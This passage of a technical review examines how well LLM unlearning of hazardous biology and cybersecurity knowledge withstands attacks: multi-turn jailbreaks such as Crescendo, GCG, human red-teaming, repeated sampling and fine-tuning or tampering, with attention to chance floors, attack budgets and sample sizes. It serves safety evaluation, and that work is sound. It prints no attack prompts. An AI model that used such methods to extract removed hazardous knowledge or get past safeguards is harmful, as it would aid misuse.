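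*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) instead compares two unlearned models by dividing the points one regains by the points the other regains. It counts any score below 25 per cent after unlearning as 25 per cent, because a broken model that climbs from 20 per cent back to chance has not recovered any knowledge. The same precaution makes sense for the recovered share.

Two unlearning methods are also hard to compare because a model with a higher score before the attack has less to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by saving a copy of each model after every pass through the unlearning data, attacking every copy, and comparing the copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. Nobody has yet done this for a multi-turn attack.

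### The original model under the same attack

Diamant and colleagues give no score for either original model under Crescendo, dialogue injection or enhanced GCG, which makes the unlearned models' low scores hard to interpret. Under Crescendo, all but one of the unlearned models scored between about 25 and 34 per cent. If Crescendo also brought the original Llama-3-8B down from 69.1 per cent to around 30, then the five-turn script stops models from answering multiple-choice questions, and the low scores have little to do with unlearning. If the original stayed near 69 per cent, the unlearning must have caused the difference, either by removing knowledge or by making the models break down in conversation.

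The original models scored almost as well when worked examples preceded the question. Zephyr's score fell from 65.9 per cent to between 63.6 and 65.0, so the correction is small here. ELM's best result with examples, 55.8 per cent, is a recovered share of 74 per cent measured against the original asked directly, and 79 per cent against the original given the same examples. But a few worked examples disturb a model less than a conversation about whether it will cooperate, so these results cannot replace the originals' missing scores in such conversations.

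Measuring the original model's scores under these attacks would take little work. The whole benchmark ran on one GPU, and the two multi-turn attacks are mostly fixed text. Enhanced GCG tailors a passage to each unlearned model, and the tester could add the same passages before the questions given to the original model. An adaptive attacker would have to hold new conversations with the original model, under the same budget, because its earlier messages responded to the unlearned model's replies.

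The correction can also be large. When Pan and Wang removed the answer letter that the GA version of Llama chose first, its score rose from 25.0 to 75.7 per cent. The original model scored 66.9 per cent when asked directly, so the recovered share appears to be (75.7 − 25.0) / (66.9 − 25.0), or 121 per cent. But the original scored 83.1 per cent under the same procedure, where guessing alone would score 50, so the surviving share is (75.7 − 50) / (83.1 − 50), or 78 per cent.

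Scale AI's human experiment has fewer reference scores than either of these. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* gives no score on the 43 free-response questions for the original model, with or without an attack, or for the unlearned model asked directly. Two of the six automated attacks obtained one answer each, so the unlearned model probably scored low when asked directly.

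The original model's multiple-choice score of 70.7 per cent gives a rough estimate of how many of the 43 questions it would have answered. If it knew a fraction k of the answers and guessed the rest at random, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.707, so k is about 0.61, or 26 questions. The red teamers' 22 implied successes would be about 84 per cent of that, a much worse result for RMU than "51.2 per cent" suggests. The original model might have answered fewer than 26 when asked directly, because recalling an answer is harder than recognising it, but red teamers with 240 hours might have got more than 26 out of it.

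### Why the floor can be higher than 25 per cent

A model that knows nothing about the subject can score above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options, because some WMDP questions are easier to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O’Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three larger language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 per cent. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before WMDP came out. All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, whereas three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues class these 405 as shortcut questions and recommend testing on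 the other 868, which they call the robust set.

A model that knows biology can sometimes pick out the one true statement among four options without seeing the question, so a correct answer given this way is not always a shortcut. The scores of models trained without the hazardous text fit this reading. On the 405 questions, these models scored 17 to 24 points lower than a model trained on everything, a larger gap than on the robust set. Dropping these questions removes many giveaways but also discards some real evidence of knowledge.

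The same team tried a second remedy, a fill-in version of the test known as cloze. The model is given the question without the options. The tester then computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options with each other, and longer answers get no advantage from their length. The team removed about 200 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. Random choice still scores 25 per cent.

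### Models that never read the hazardous text

The best way to find the floor is to test a model that never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents about dual-use biology, starting from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter dropped every document with at least two of these terms, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the last stage it passed flagged documents to a trained classifier, which restored many of the harmless ones.

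| Training data | All biology questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze version | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

The filtered models still scored 40 or 41 per cent on the full set of biology questions, so more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing did not depend on the hazardous text that the filters removed. Some of the remaining margin may come from real knowledge, because no filter catches everything and ordinary biology helps with some questions. But the strong filter's word list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous papers in a labelled test sample, and both filtered models scored close to 25 per cent on the cloze version. Most of the remaining margin therefore probably came from comparing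 the options.

O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models had not learned the multiple-choice format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any about the hazardous subjects. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between their scores.

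These models change how a tester should interpret a score of 25 per cent. A model that lacked only the hazardous knowledge would probably score well above that on the full set, because it could still read the options and notice which looked most plausible. Most work on unlearning treats 25 per cent as the target, but an unlearned model with that score is doing worse than an ignorant one and has probably lost some of its ability to use the options, along with or instead of the knowledge.

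In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which like RMU scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. The resulting model scored lower on multiple-choice questions than the filtered models, which had never seen the text, but slightly higher on the cloze version. When the models were trained further on harmless Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores stayed the same, while the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off.

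A higher floor also weakens some reports of recovery. If an attack only restores a broken model's ability to take tests, the model's score could rise from 25 to about 40 per cent with no hazardous knowledge involved, and a model that came to favour the longest option could reach 46. That habit could in principle explain the 45.8 per cent that Zephyr with ELM reached under dialogue injection, but not the 54.1 per cent it reached under Crescendo or the 62.5 per cent that enhanced GCG obtained from the OrthoGrad version of Llama. Raising the assumed floor from 25 to 40 per cent lowers the surviving share for Zephyr with ELM under Crescendo from 71 to 54 per cent. Both shares use the original model's direct score because its score under attack is missing. The 40 per cent floor comes from different models, so the lower share is only illustrative.

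The worry about habits has some support. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by directly altering the activations, using changes tuned on 32 other questions to make correct answers more likely. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version. They suspect that the attack taught the models a general trick for choosing among options. An attack can therefore raise the floor, meaning the score a model gets without the hazardous knowledge, so a tester has to measure the floor both with and without the attack.

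Answer leakage could also produce a "success" against a model that never had the knowledge, because the attacker may supply the facts in conversation. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, then tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could see the abstract.

The filtered models are public, so researchers could use them to measure the floor of a multi-turn attack. They would first have to train the models to hold a conversation, since O'Brien and colleagues left that step out.

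### When a damaged model looks safe

Anything that stops a model from answering lowers its success rate under attack. If an unlearned model still knew everything the original Zephyr knew, but broke down in nine conversations out of ten and then picked a letter at random, it would score 0.1 × 65.9 + 0.9 × 25, or 29.1 per cent. A tester who saw only that number would conclude that the unlearning had almost completely worked.

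Diamant and colleagues wrote their boundary questions to detect damage of this kind close to the unlearned subject. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories per domain and write four safe questions for each category, matching the technical depth and style of the originals. The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the score on the hazardous biology questions under enhanced GCG, the strongest attack on all five unlearned versions.

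| Version of Llama-3-8B | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary questions | Hazardous questions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 | Not reported |
| RMU | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 | 28.1 |
| ELM | 53.9 | 66.3 | 48 | 49.1 |
| NPO | 49.0 | 54.2 | 36 | 54.2 |
| SimNPO | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 | 60.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 53.8 | 62.1 | 38 | 62.5 |

RMU looks by far the safest in the last column, but it also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 60 to 40 per cent and its boundary score from 100 to 26. The model's resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge is gone.

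The RMU version that the team made for the cybersecurity test is a more extreme case. It scored 26.6 per cent when asked directly and about the same under all three attacks, so its recovered share is zero or slightly below. It scored 23.0 per cent on MMLU and 25 per cent on the cybersecurity boundary questions, where the original model scored 97. No unlearned version of either model scored lower on the cybersecurity test under its strongest attack, but this one could not answer questions on any subject.

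The original Llama's perfect score is a reason for some caution about the boundary questions. Diamant and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for doctoral-level questions, yet a small model that gets a quarter of school and college biology questions wrong answered all 100 correctly. The questions must be much easier than intended, perhaps because they rely on well-known facts or because the right option stands out. Nobody has reported how a model does on them when it sees only the options. A test this easy will miss mild damage, since a model could forget a good deal of advanced biology and still get nearly everything right. A fall to 26 per cent is therefore severe, and it shows that whatever made the questions easy for the original no longer helped the RMU version.

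A model that is damaged under direct questioning can still be vulnerable to attack, though. The SimNPO version of Llama was about as badly damaged as the RMU version, with a lower MMLU score and a boundary score of 29. Enhanced GCG still raised its score on the hazardous questions to 60.1 per cent, so the damage must have been at least partly reversible. RMU's damage may be harder to reverse, or RMU may have removed more of the knowledge. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

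Putting the safe questions through the same attack could help to separate them. If the passage that elicited hazardous answers from the SimNPO version also restored its boundary score, the attack had repaired the model. If the equivalent passage restored the RMU version's answers to safe questions but left it at 28 per cent on the hazardous ones, that would be good evidence that the hazardous knowledge was missing or unusually well hidden. If both scores stayed at chance, the attack would have revealed nothing about what the model knows. The same check would work for Crescendo, with a boundary question replacing the WMDP question at the fifth turn. Diamant and colleagues ran this check only with worked examples placed before the questions, and all the unlearned models except ELM's fell to about 25 per cent on safe biology.

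## How budget, repetition and sample size shape the rate

An attack success rate (ASR) can be compared with its reference scores only if the attacker had the same budget for each, because all of them tend to rise with more attempts. An ASR is the share of questions answered at a given budget. In Scale AI's human experiment it was 51.2 per cent after 240 hours of work, and it would probably have been lower after 24 hours.

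### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5 per cent, a tester using the same attack on the same model would report a success rate of 5 per cent with one attempt per question and about 64 per cent with 20.

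The calculation treats every question as equally hard. Suppose instead that the attack works half the time on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest. The rate for one attempt is still 5 per cent, but 20 attempts raise it only to about 10 per cent, because repetition doesn't help with the other nine-tenths. When questions differ in difficulty, the true rate for repeated attempts is always lower than the formula gives, so it can't be calculated from the average rate for one attempt. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times to estimate its probability of success, since a single try isn't enough to measure it.

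Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models, drawing 49 replies per request at each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the sampling became more random. Randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost zero to slightly above it. Even a 1 per cent chance per reply gives a request a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

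Attempts are often not independent either. If the five turns of a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, 20 turns in four conversations count as about four attempts, and the 64 per cent in the example falls to 19 per cent. If the tester always takes the most probable answer letter, as most WMDP tests do, repeating the same prompt returns the same letter and does not raise the success rate. Human red teamers can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because those who learn from failures may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first.

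### Repeated sampling from unlearned models

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. Chatbots usually sample from the probable tokens, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that a Llama 2 model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter gave correct answers when its outputs were sampled, although greedy decoding had suggested that it remembered nothing. In one of the paper's tests, greedy decoding again indicated that unlearning had succeeded, but the upper bound on expected leakage exceeded 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. The test therefore could not rule out leakage on those questions, although a high upper bound does not show that leakage occurred.

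*Leak@k* turns repeated sampling into a measure. Its leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If the grader marks each answer simply right or wrong, this is the chance that at least one of the k is right. Drawing only k answers would give a noisy estimate, so the tester draws a larger number n, counts the c right ones, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one of them:

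estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 10 right answers in 200 samples, the estimate for k = 20 is 66 per cent. The tester averages these estimates over the questions to account for differences in difficulty.

The largest published results come from testing a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model that has never encountered them. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer in k samples, as judged by another model.

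| Version of the model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 10.9 | 30.7 | 43.7 | 55.2 |
| RULE-GradDiff (the paper's own method) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Trained without these authors | 16.9 | 38.0 | 50.8 | 62.2 |

The NPO version's rate rose from 20.6 per cent with one sample to 47.6 per cent with eight. It would have reached 84 per cent if all the questions were equally hard. *Leak@k* fits the slower rise with a power law, in which the share of questions still unanswered after k samples is proportional to k^−γ. For NPO, γ is 0.223, so halving that share takes about 22 times as many samples.

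In the bottom row, a model that never learned about these authors still "leaked" 62.2 per cent of the answers in 128 samples, through lucky guesses and perhaps some lenient grading. The NPO version's 74.5 per cent is only about 12 points above that floor. *Leak@k* concludes that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, but on this evidence BLUR-NPO did no worse than the model that never learned the material.

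RULE-GradDiff has the opposite problem. Its training repeatedly samples answers from the model, finds the ones that leak, and unlearns those too. The resulting leakage rate of 4.1 per cent, which the paper presents as a success, is far below what a model without the knowledge would score by guessing. This suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answers, which it may still contain.

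On the biology part of WMDP, *Leak@k* found that an RMU version of Zephyr-7B leaked more with each increase in k when the sampling was highly random, both on multiple-choice questions and in free response. The free-response result is more informative, because eight random guesses at a multiple-choice question will include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. It still lacks a baseline, since nobody sampled a model that had never learned the material. Extra samples did not help against the NPO version, which had stopped answering. It stayed at 26 per cent on the multiple-choice questions however many samples the team drew. When the team added a fifth option for not knowing the answer, the model chose it more than 90 per cent of the time, and in free response it wrote gibberish.

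### How much search an attack gets

Published multi-turn attacks have very different budgets. Among those listed in *TRACE* (2026), two always run three separate conversations per request. One allows up to 7 turns per conversation and the other up to 10, for maximum totals of 21 and 30 turns. Another attack makes up to six attempts in sequence and stops at the first success.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The large budget followed each attack's original design, with up to 50 exchanges per request. The small one allowed 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. A success counted only if three different judges all accepted it. The table gives the success rates for jailbreaking Llama-3-8B, which had not undergone unlearning, on 159 harmful requests.

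| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Small budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 61.0 | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| XTeaming | 76.6 | 45.3 | 39.0 |
| CoA | 83.7 | 62.9 | 34.6 |
| FITD | 93.1 | 88.7 | 22.6 |
| ActorBreaker | 52.2 | 25.2 | 18.9 |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first when every attack had the same budget and judges. XTeaming lost 31 points from the smaller budget alone, because it relies on starting again with new strategies. Its original rate therefore depended on repeated attempts as much as on the quality of its messages.

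Automated tests of unlearned models have mostly used small attack budgets. Diamant and colleagues gave Crescendo one five-turn conversation per question, so their scores do not measure what 10 or 50 varied conversations would recover. The large budget in *MT-JailBench* allows ten times as many messages.

### What a human success cost

Scale AI's red teamers spent 240 hours to get about 22 successes, roughly 11 hours each. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reports an average of 20.5 minutes per successful submission. At that pace, 22 successes would take seven and a half hours, or 3 per cent of the 240 hours.

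The average covers only successful submissions. The 240 hours would also include time spent on questions that nobody solved, on abandoned conversations about questions that someone later solved, and on learning how the model behaved. Leaving out unsuccessful attempts makes attacks look quicker than they are, because red teamers are more likely to give up on slow attempts.

An estimate of the time needed to recover a particular answer should therefore start from 11 hours rather than 20 minutes, and allow for a substantial chance of getting nothing. A second team might do better, because it could begin with the wording that worked for the first. The most useful missing figure is the number of successes at intervals, for example after 60, 120 and 180 hours. If most came early, 51.2 per cent would be close to the most this group could extract, but if they were still arriving steadily at the end,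 it would be only a lower bound.

### Taking the best of several attacks

If a question counts as answered when any one of several attacks succeeds, adding another attack can never lower the success rate. Some of the rise is real, because the new attack can recover knowledge the others missed. The rest comes from lucky guesses, which inflate multiple-choice results most. Free-response questions reduce this inflation but don't eliminate it. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of guessing an answer, it will guess it at least once in 20 independent tries about a third of the time.

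Taking the highest score of any single attack is safer but still biased upward. A guesser's score on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the best of 20 runs would average about 27 per cent instead of 25. On a set of 43 multiple-choice questions, the best of 20 would average about 37 per cent. The large gains in WMDP++ are far too big to be explained by this kind of luck, but a two-point gain for the best of many attacks could be.

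A tester can remove this selection effect by choosing the best attack on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. For a union, the tester can run the whole set of attacks on a model that never learned the subject and use its union score as the floor.

### Conversation or just more tries

Comparisons between multi-turn and single-turn attacks often give the multi-turn attack more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86 per cent for a five-turn jailbreak and 35 per cent for a single turn, and attributes the difference to the gradual, adaptive conversation. But five independent single-turn attempts, each with a 35 per cent chance, would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time. That figure would be lower if some requests were harder than others, so the conversation may still have helped, but the comparison cannot show whether it did.

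The scoring method can hide how many chances a multi-turn attack had to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, report one success rate based only on the last reply of a conversation and another that counts a success on any of the first ten turns. The any-turn rate gives the attack up to ten chances, so it should be compared with the rate for a single-turn attack allowed ten attempts.

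Repeating an unaltered harmful request can work almost as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each request from Llama 2 7B Chat, and at least one reply succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88 per cent on this model with a similar number of attempts, although a slightly different judge graded those replies.

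A few studies match the budgets more closely, and their results are mixed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, gave Crescendo and three single-turn attacks the same number of queries. Two of the single-turn attacks, PAIR and its relative TAP, did better than Crescendo overall, but Crescendo did better than both on the targets that were hardest to break. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker model to make another AI agent break its rules. The attacker's success rate peaked at 77.4 per cent with up to three turns and at 73.1 per cent with one turn and a larger token allowance. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allowed one conversation of up to five turns and tuned its single-turn rivals to make roughly as many calls to the target.

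In *MultiBreak* (2026), with one attempt per harmful request, multi-turn dialogues succeeded more often than single-turn prompts written for the same requests. This is evidence that conversation itself raises the success rate, but each multi-turn attempt was a whole dialogue that could contain six messages, and a different program wrote the single-turn prompts.

The benefit of multiple turns may also depend on the attack technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tested attempts to make AI agents carry out unauthorised payments. One class of attack, which used forged data, succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn ones. The other six classes together succeeded 9 times in 36,020 single-turn attempts and 18 times in 34,253 multi-turn ones. Across all seven classes, the multi-turn success rate was nearly fourteen times the single-turn rate (our calculation), almost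 entirely because of the forged-data attacks.

All of these studies measured compliance or prohibited actions, so none settles whether conversation helps to recover unlearned knowledge. A direct test would put the same free-response questions to one unlearned model, with the attacker sending either 20 messages in a single conversation or one message in each of 20 new conversations. Grading one final answer per question in both conditions would keep the number of graded answers equal. The attacker should also be able to read earlier replies in both, because otherwise the test would confuse the effect of context with that of learning from mistakes. If the single conversation then recovered more, the accumulated context would be the likely reason.

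### How the attacker's ability changes the rate

Panfilov and colleagues also tested how much the success rate depends on the attacker. They paired 22 attacker models, trained not to refuse the task, with 29 targets, for more than 600 combinations. Each attack had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. Attackers that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, succeeded more often, and targets that scored higher were generally harder to break.

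They measured the gap between attacker and target as δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where a and t are the two MMLU-Pro scores and logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). They then fitted a straight line to the logit of the success rate, which gives an S-shaped curve for the rate. With the median slope and intercept across targets, the line is 1.73δ − 0.79. An attacker with the same score as its target would succeed on about 31 per cent of requests. An attacker scoring 62 per cent would succeed on about 71 per cent of requests against a target scoring 38 per cent, and on about 7 per cent against a target scoring 82 per cent.

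The curve cannot be applied directly to Scale AI's experiment. Scale AI's team unlearned the chat version of Llama-3-8B, one of four early Llama models that resisted attack much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues left it out of the median. Attackers in their study also needed to make the target comply, not give correct biology answers. Success correlated more strongly with an attacker's scores in the social sciences than in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion mattered more than technical knowledge. Scale AI's team had guessed that eliciting unlearned biology would require subject expertise. Both could be right, since persuading a model is a different task from steering it around damaged vocabulary.

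A stronger attacker is also more likely to know the answers and leak them to the target model. If the success rate in an unlearning test rises with the attacker's ability, the cause could therefore be either better questioning or more leaked answers.

Ability also affects how well an attacker recognises success. In the same study, changing the model that judged replies during the attack hardly affected the rate when success on any of 25 attempts counted, but it did when only the top-ranked attempt counted, because better judges picked better attempts. A novice who extracts 25 different answers about biology, one of them correct, may not be able to tell which one is correct.

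### What 43 questions can show

Even with a fixed budget and attacker, the rate depends on which questions the tester happened to draw. An exact 95 per cent (Clopper-Pearson) interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 22 successes in 43, the lower limit is the rate at which 22 or more successes would occur 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 22 or fewer would be equally rare. These limits are about 35 and 67 per cent. For the 11 successes of the automated attacks combined, they are about 14 and 41 per cent.

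These intervals account only for the random sampling of questions. The real uncertainty is larger, because results could also change with a different group of red teamers, another unlearned version of the model or mistakes in grading.

The overlap of the intervals between 35 and 41 per cent does not make the human advantage doubtful, because people and programs attacked the same questions. The difficulty of a question affects both rates in the same direction, and comparing separate intervals ignores this. A paired test such as McNemar's sets aside the questions on which both succeeded or both failed, and checks whether the remaining ones divide more unevenly than chance would explain.

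The published totals do not give the overlap between the two sets of successes, but they limit the possible p-values. If people solved all 11 of the questions that the programs solved, the questions that only one side solved would split 11 to 0 in favour of people, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.001. If the two sets did not overlap, the split would be 22 to 11, with a p-value of 0.08. An overlap of four or more would bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Chance alone would produce an overlap of five or six, so the human advantage is probably real. A list of which questions each side solved would show whether the difference is significant.

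A sample this small is weakest as evidence of safety. If an attack failed on all 43 questions, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/43), or about 6.7 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take 299 questions without a success. Both limits apply only to the tester's budget. If the 43 failures came from one attempt per question, and each attempt had a 6.7 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts at each question would recover about 75 per cent of the answers.

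## What the rate implies about the model's weights and about misuse

People usually want to draw conclusions from an attack success rate that go beyond the conversations it was measured on. They may want to know whether the model's weights (its parameters) still contain the hazardous knowledge, or whether the model could help someone cause harm.

Successful attacks are much better evidence about what the model's weights contain than failed ones. If a model gives a correct answer that it could not have guessed or taken from the attacker's messages, its weights must still contain the knowledge in some form. A failure shows only that this attacker, with this budget, did not elicit the knowledge. Asking more questions does not remove this limitation, because a long run of failures puts an upper bound only on the success rate of the attack that was tried.

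### Prompts compared with changes to the model

A tester who has the weights can search for knowledge by altering the model itself, usually through fine-tuning, a short period of further training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared such tampering with attacks that change only the prompt. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions for each method as the unlearning progressed. Adding one published model gave them 65 models in total.

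The team ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on these models. The tampering attacks disturbed the model's internal values, deleted some of its weights, or fine-tuned it on biology papers or unrelated Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning took at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. The prompt attacks all used a single turn. Each attack had to work for any question, which made it harder to force particular answers.

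To pick one version per method, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) / (original biology score − 25%)

A model that dropped to chance on biology and lost nothing else would score 1. General ability is a weighted average of three tests, one of which, MT-Bench, rates long written answers. For six of the methods, the table gives the best version's biology scores, with MMLU in the last column. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on harmless text. RepNoise turns activations on harmful text into noise, representation rerouting is a form of circuit breaking, and TAR trains the model to withstand fine-tuning.

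| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Asked directly | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 |

After representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the model's score by two points, while tampering raised it by 40. A tester who used only prompts would therefore conclude that the method had worked almost perfectly. Che and colleagues also attacked the original model, which gives a proper baseline for calculating the share of knowledge that survived unlearning. For representation rerouting, that share is (66 − 25) / (71 − 25), or 89 per cent. It is 100 per cent for ELM and 70 per cent for RMU. If the true floor is nearer 40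 per cent, as results from models trained on filtered data suggest, RMU's share falls to 55 per cent, which is still large.

The model trained with TAR resisted tampering best, but its MT-Bench rating fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10, so it could barely write a useful answer. GradDiff damaged the model's writing almost as much, yet tampering brought its biology score back to 67 per cent.

The prompt attacks did not even predict which method would better resist tampering. They raised the score by eight points for RMU and one for RepNoise, but tampering recovered less from RMU. A low success rate from prompts is therefore weak evidence of how much fine-tuning would recover.

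A model's fine-tuning score is usually, but not always, an upper estimate of what single-turn prompts can recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Most of the 65 models are successive versions from the same training runs, so these counts provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

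The success of milder tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, correlated more closely with the success of prompts. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83, when the four included tampering attacks.

It is uncertain whether the upper estimate holds for conversation. Che and colleagues ran a multi-turn attack only on nine models with different kinds of safety training, and they counted compliance as success. The results correlated well with those of tampering attacks, but nine models is a small sample. Conversation can also be the stronger attack. In biology tests by Diamant and colleagues, Crescendo recovered more than a white-box prompt did from one of the ten models. A better test would fine-tune the RMU model that Scale AI's red teamers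 questioned, then ask it the same free-response questions.

### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

A high score after fine-tuning does not prove that the knowledge was in the weights beforehand, because the model may have learned it during fine-tuning. Even a model that had never encountered biology would score higher after training on biology papers.

Feng and colleagues argue that many tests of unlearning leave this possibility open. They also found that recovery depended on the answer format. After fine-tuning, unlearned models regained most of the original's biology score when the tester took the most probable letter as the answer, but not when the tester compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly after unlearning with NPO. Part of the apparent recovery may therefore have been a restored ability to choose letters. Enhanced GCG also scored higher by letter (53.9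 per cent) than when the model wrote its answers (26.3 per cent).

Feng and colleagues suspect that even a prompt could teach a model the answers. They calculate that a 100-token passage can hold about 1,500 bits, while identifying the right letter for 55 per cent of roughly 1,300 questions takes about 1,430. The passage therefore has room for the answers, but this does not show that it contains them. An attacker who optimises the passage on fewer than ten questions does not have the answers to the rest.

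In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test that largely separates the two explanations. They first define removal. Suppose the lighthouse's lamp was equally likely to have changed in 1931 or 1932. Let Y be the true year, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, in which case someone who examined the unlearned weights would have only an even chance of guessing the year.

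Deeb and Roger use fine-tuning to estimate whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights or only hid them. They divide a set of unrelated facts into five parts, unlearn all five, fine-tune the model on four and test it on the fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, training on four parts does not teach the model the fifth. If the model now answers questions about the fifth part correctly, the unlearning probably hid those facts rather than removing them.

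They applied the test mainly to Llama-3-8B, using dates of historical events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with questions that shared information removed. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Where unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent, the unlearned model, once retrained, reached at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original scored 70 per cent, the unlearned model would score at least 61.6 per cent, which is 81 per cent of the original's margin over guessing.

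Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays as a control. A model that had never learned them scored at most 31.2 per cent on the held-out birthdays after training on the others, so retraining by itself added little. When they taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, retraining recovered little for two of the three unlearning methods, and scores stayed below 35 per cent. Facts that a model learned recently may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. Tests that unlearn newly taught facts about invented people could therefore make a method look better than it would on hazardous biology.

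*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) adds evidence that fine-tuning an unlearned model often restores access to knowledge still in its weights rather than teaching it again. Fine-tuning on text from either the biology or the cybersecurity part of WMDP also restored knowledge of the other subject, and biology papers are unlikely to teach a model much about computer security.

Deeb and Roger warn that a low score on their test would not prove that the knowledge had been removed either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, making four-fifths of the facts accessible might not expose the rest.

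### How quickly the knowledge returns

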